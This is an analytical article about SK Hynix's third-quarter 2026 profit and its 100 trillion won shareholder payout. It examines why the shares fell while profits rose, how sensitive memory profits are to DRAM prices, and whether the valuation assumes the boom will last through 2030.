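On 28 October SK Hynix reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won for the third quarter, 38% more than in the second. It also announced plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, having announced a 40 trillion won share buyback earlier in the year. Much of the money comes from gains on its stake in the Japanese flash maker Kioxia. Kwak said the company's principle was to share most of the gains from successful strategic investments.

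The payout equals about 9% of the company's market value that day. But a one-time investment gain is weak evidence about future profits from memory. The payout may have reassured shareholders who feared that SK Hynix would put all its cash into fabs just before a downturn.

Buybacks were also much cheaper than they would have been in July. SK Hynix raised about 40 trillion won by issuing the equivalent of 17.8 million shares in New York. At the price on 4 December, the same sum would have bought 32 million shares in Seoul.

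On the October call, the company repeated that it expected the shortage to last through 2030. *SK hynix eases AI peak fears, pushing KOSPI above 6,000* (Lee, 2026) quotes analysts who said that outlook, backed by customers' commitments, had calmed fears about the boom. This is better evidence than the Nasdaq debut that a shortage forecast can move the shares, but the company announced its record profit and the payout the same morning. AI stocks were also rising on news of Anthropic's planned share sale and its $63 billion chip deal with Broadcom. Samsung gained 9% that day, before reporting its own results.

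The effect had faded by 3 December, when the shares closed at 1.34 million won, almost the same price as on the day before the October results. They reached that price only after a six-day rally in the Korean market. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities said in The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares rise for 6th day to 1-month high on tech rally* (2026) that SK Hynix and Samsung had become attractive because they had "dropped excessively in recent weeks".

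SK Hynix shares fell 6.3% to 1.25 million won the next day, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was falling short of its internal target because its latest GPT model was selling slowly. In The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026), Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset said that investors feared the effect on data-center investment and longer-term AI demand, though some were also taking profits after the rally.

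### Why the shares fell while profits rose

A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, and a record quarter is only a small part of that. If investors start expecting a slump after 2027, the share price can fall even while this year's profits beat forecasts. The figures below are invented. They leave out profits after 2030 and the discount investors apply to money they will receive later.

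| Expected annual profit | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in June | 100 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 620 |
| Forecast made in October | 110 | 130 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 400 |

The October forecast is higher for 2026 and the same for 2027, but the total is 35% lower. Lee describes a similar change in mood before the October results, when investors sold chip shares despite strong earnings because they feared the boom would end within a year or two.

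Memory profits are especially sensitive because the boom has come mainly from higher prices. Analysts expected SK Hynix's second-quarter DRAM revenue to rise 265% from a year earlier and prices to rise 212%, according to Ansari and Garg. Those figures imply that the number of bits sold would grow only about 17%.

In the third quarter, SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and operating costs of about 21 trillion. If it sold the same chips at prices 20% lower, as Goldman Sachs expects for DRAM in 2028, its operating profit would fall by 25%. If prices halved, profit would fall by 63%. The price floors in some long-term agreements would make these declines smaller.

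Investors had doubts even near the peak. In June the shares traded at only 6.6 times the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with more than 10 times for Micron. Low multiples are common at the top of a cycle because buyers don't expect the profits to last. Park Jun-young of Hanwha Investment & Securities considered SK Hynix's multiple far too low because he thought the company could now earn strong profits "on a sustained basis", and he raised his target price to 4.3 million won, more than three times the December price.

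By 4 December SK Hynix was worth about 910 trillion won, or 11 quarters of operating profit at the third-quarter rate. At that rate, it would earn about 1,330 trillion won before tax in the 16 quarters to the end of 2030. Even if 25% went to tax, the remainder would exceed the company's market value, although SK Hynix would have to spend some of it on new fabs. Investors can believe Kwak's forecast for 2027 and still pay this price, but the price is much harder to explain if they also expect today's profits to last through 2030.
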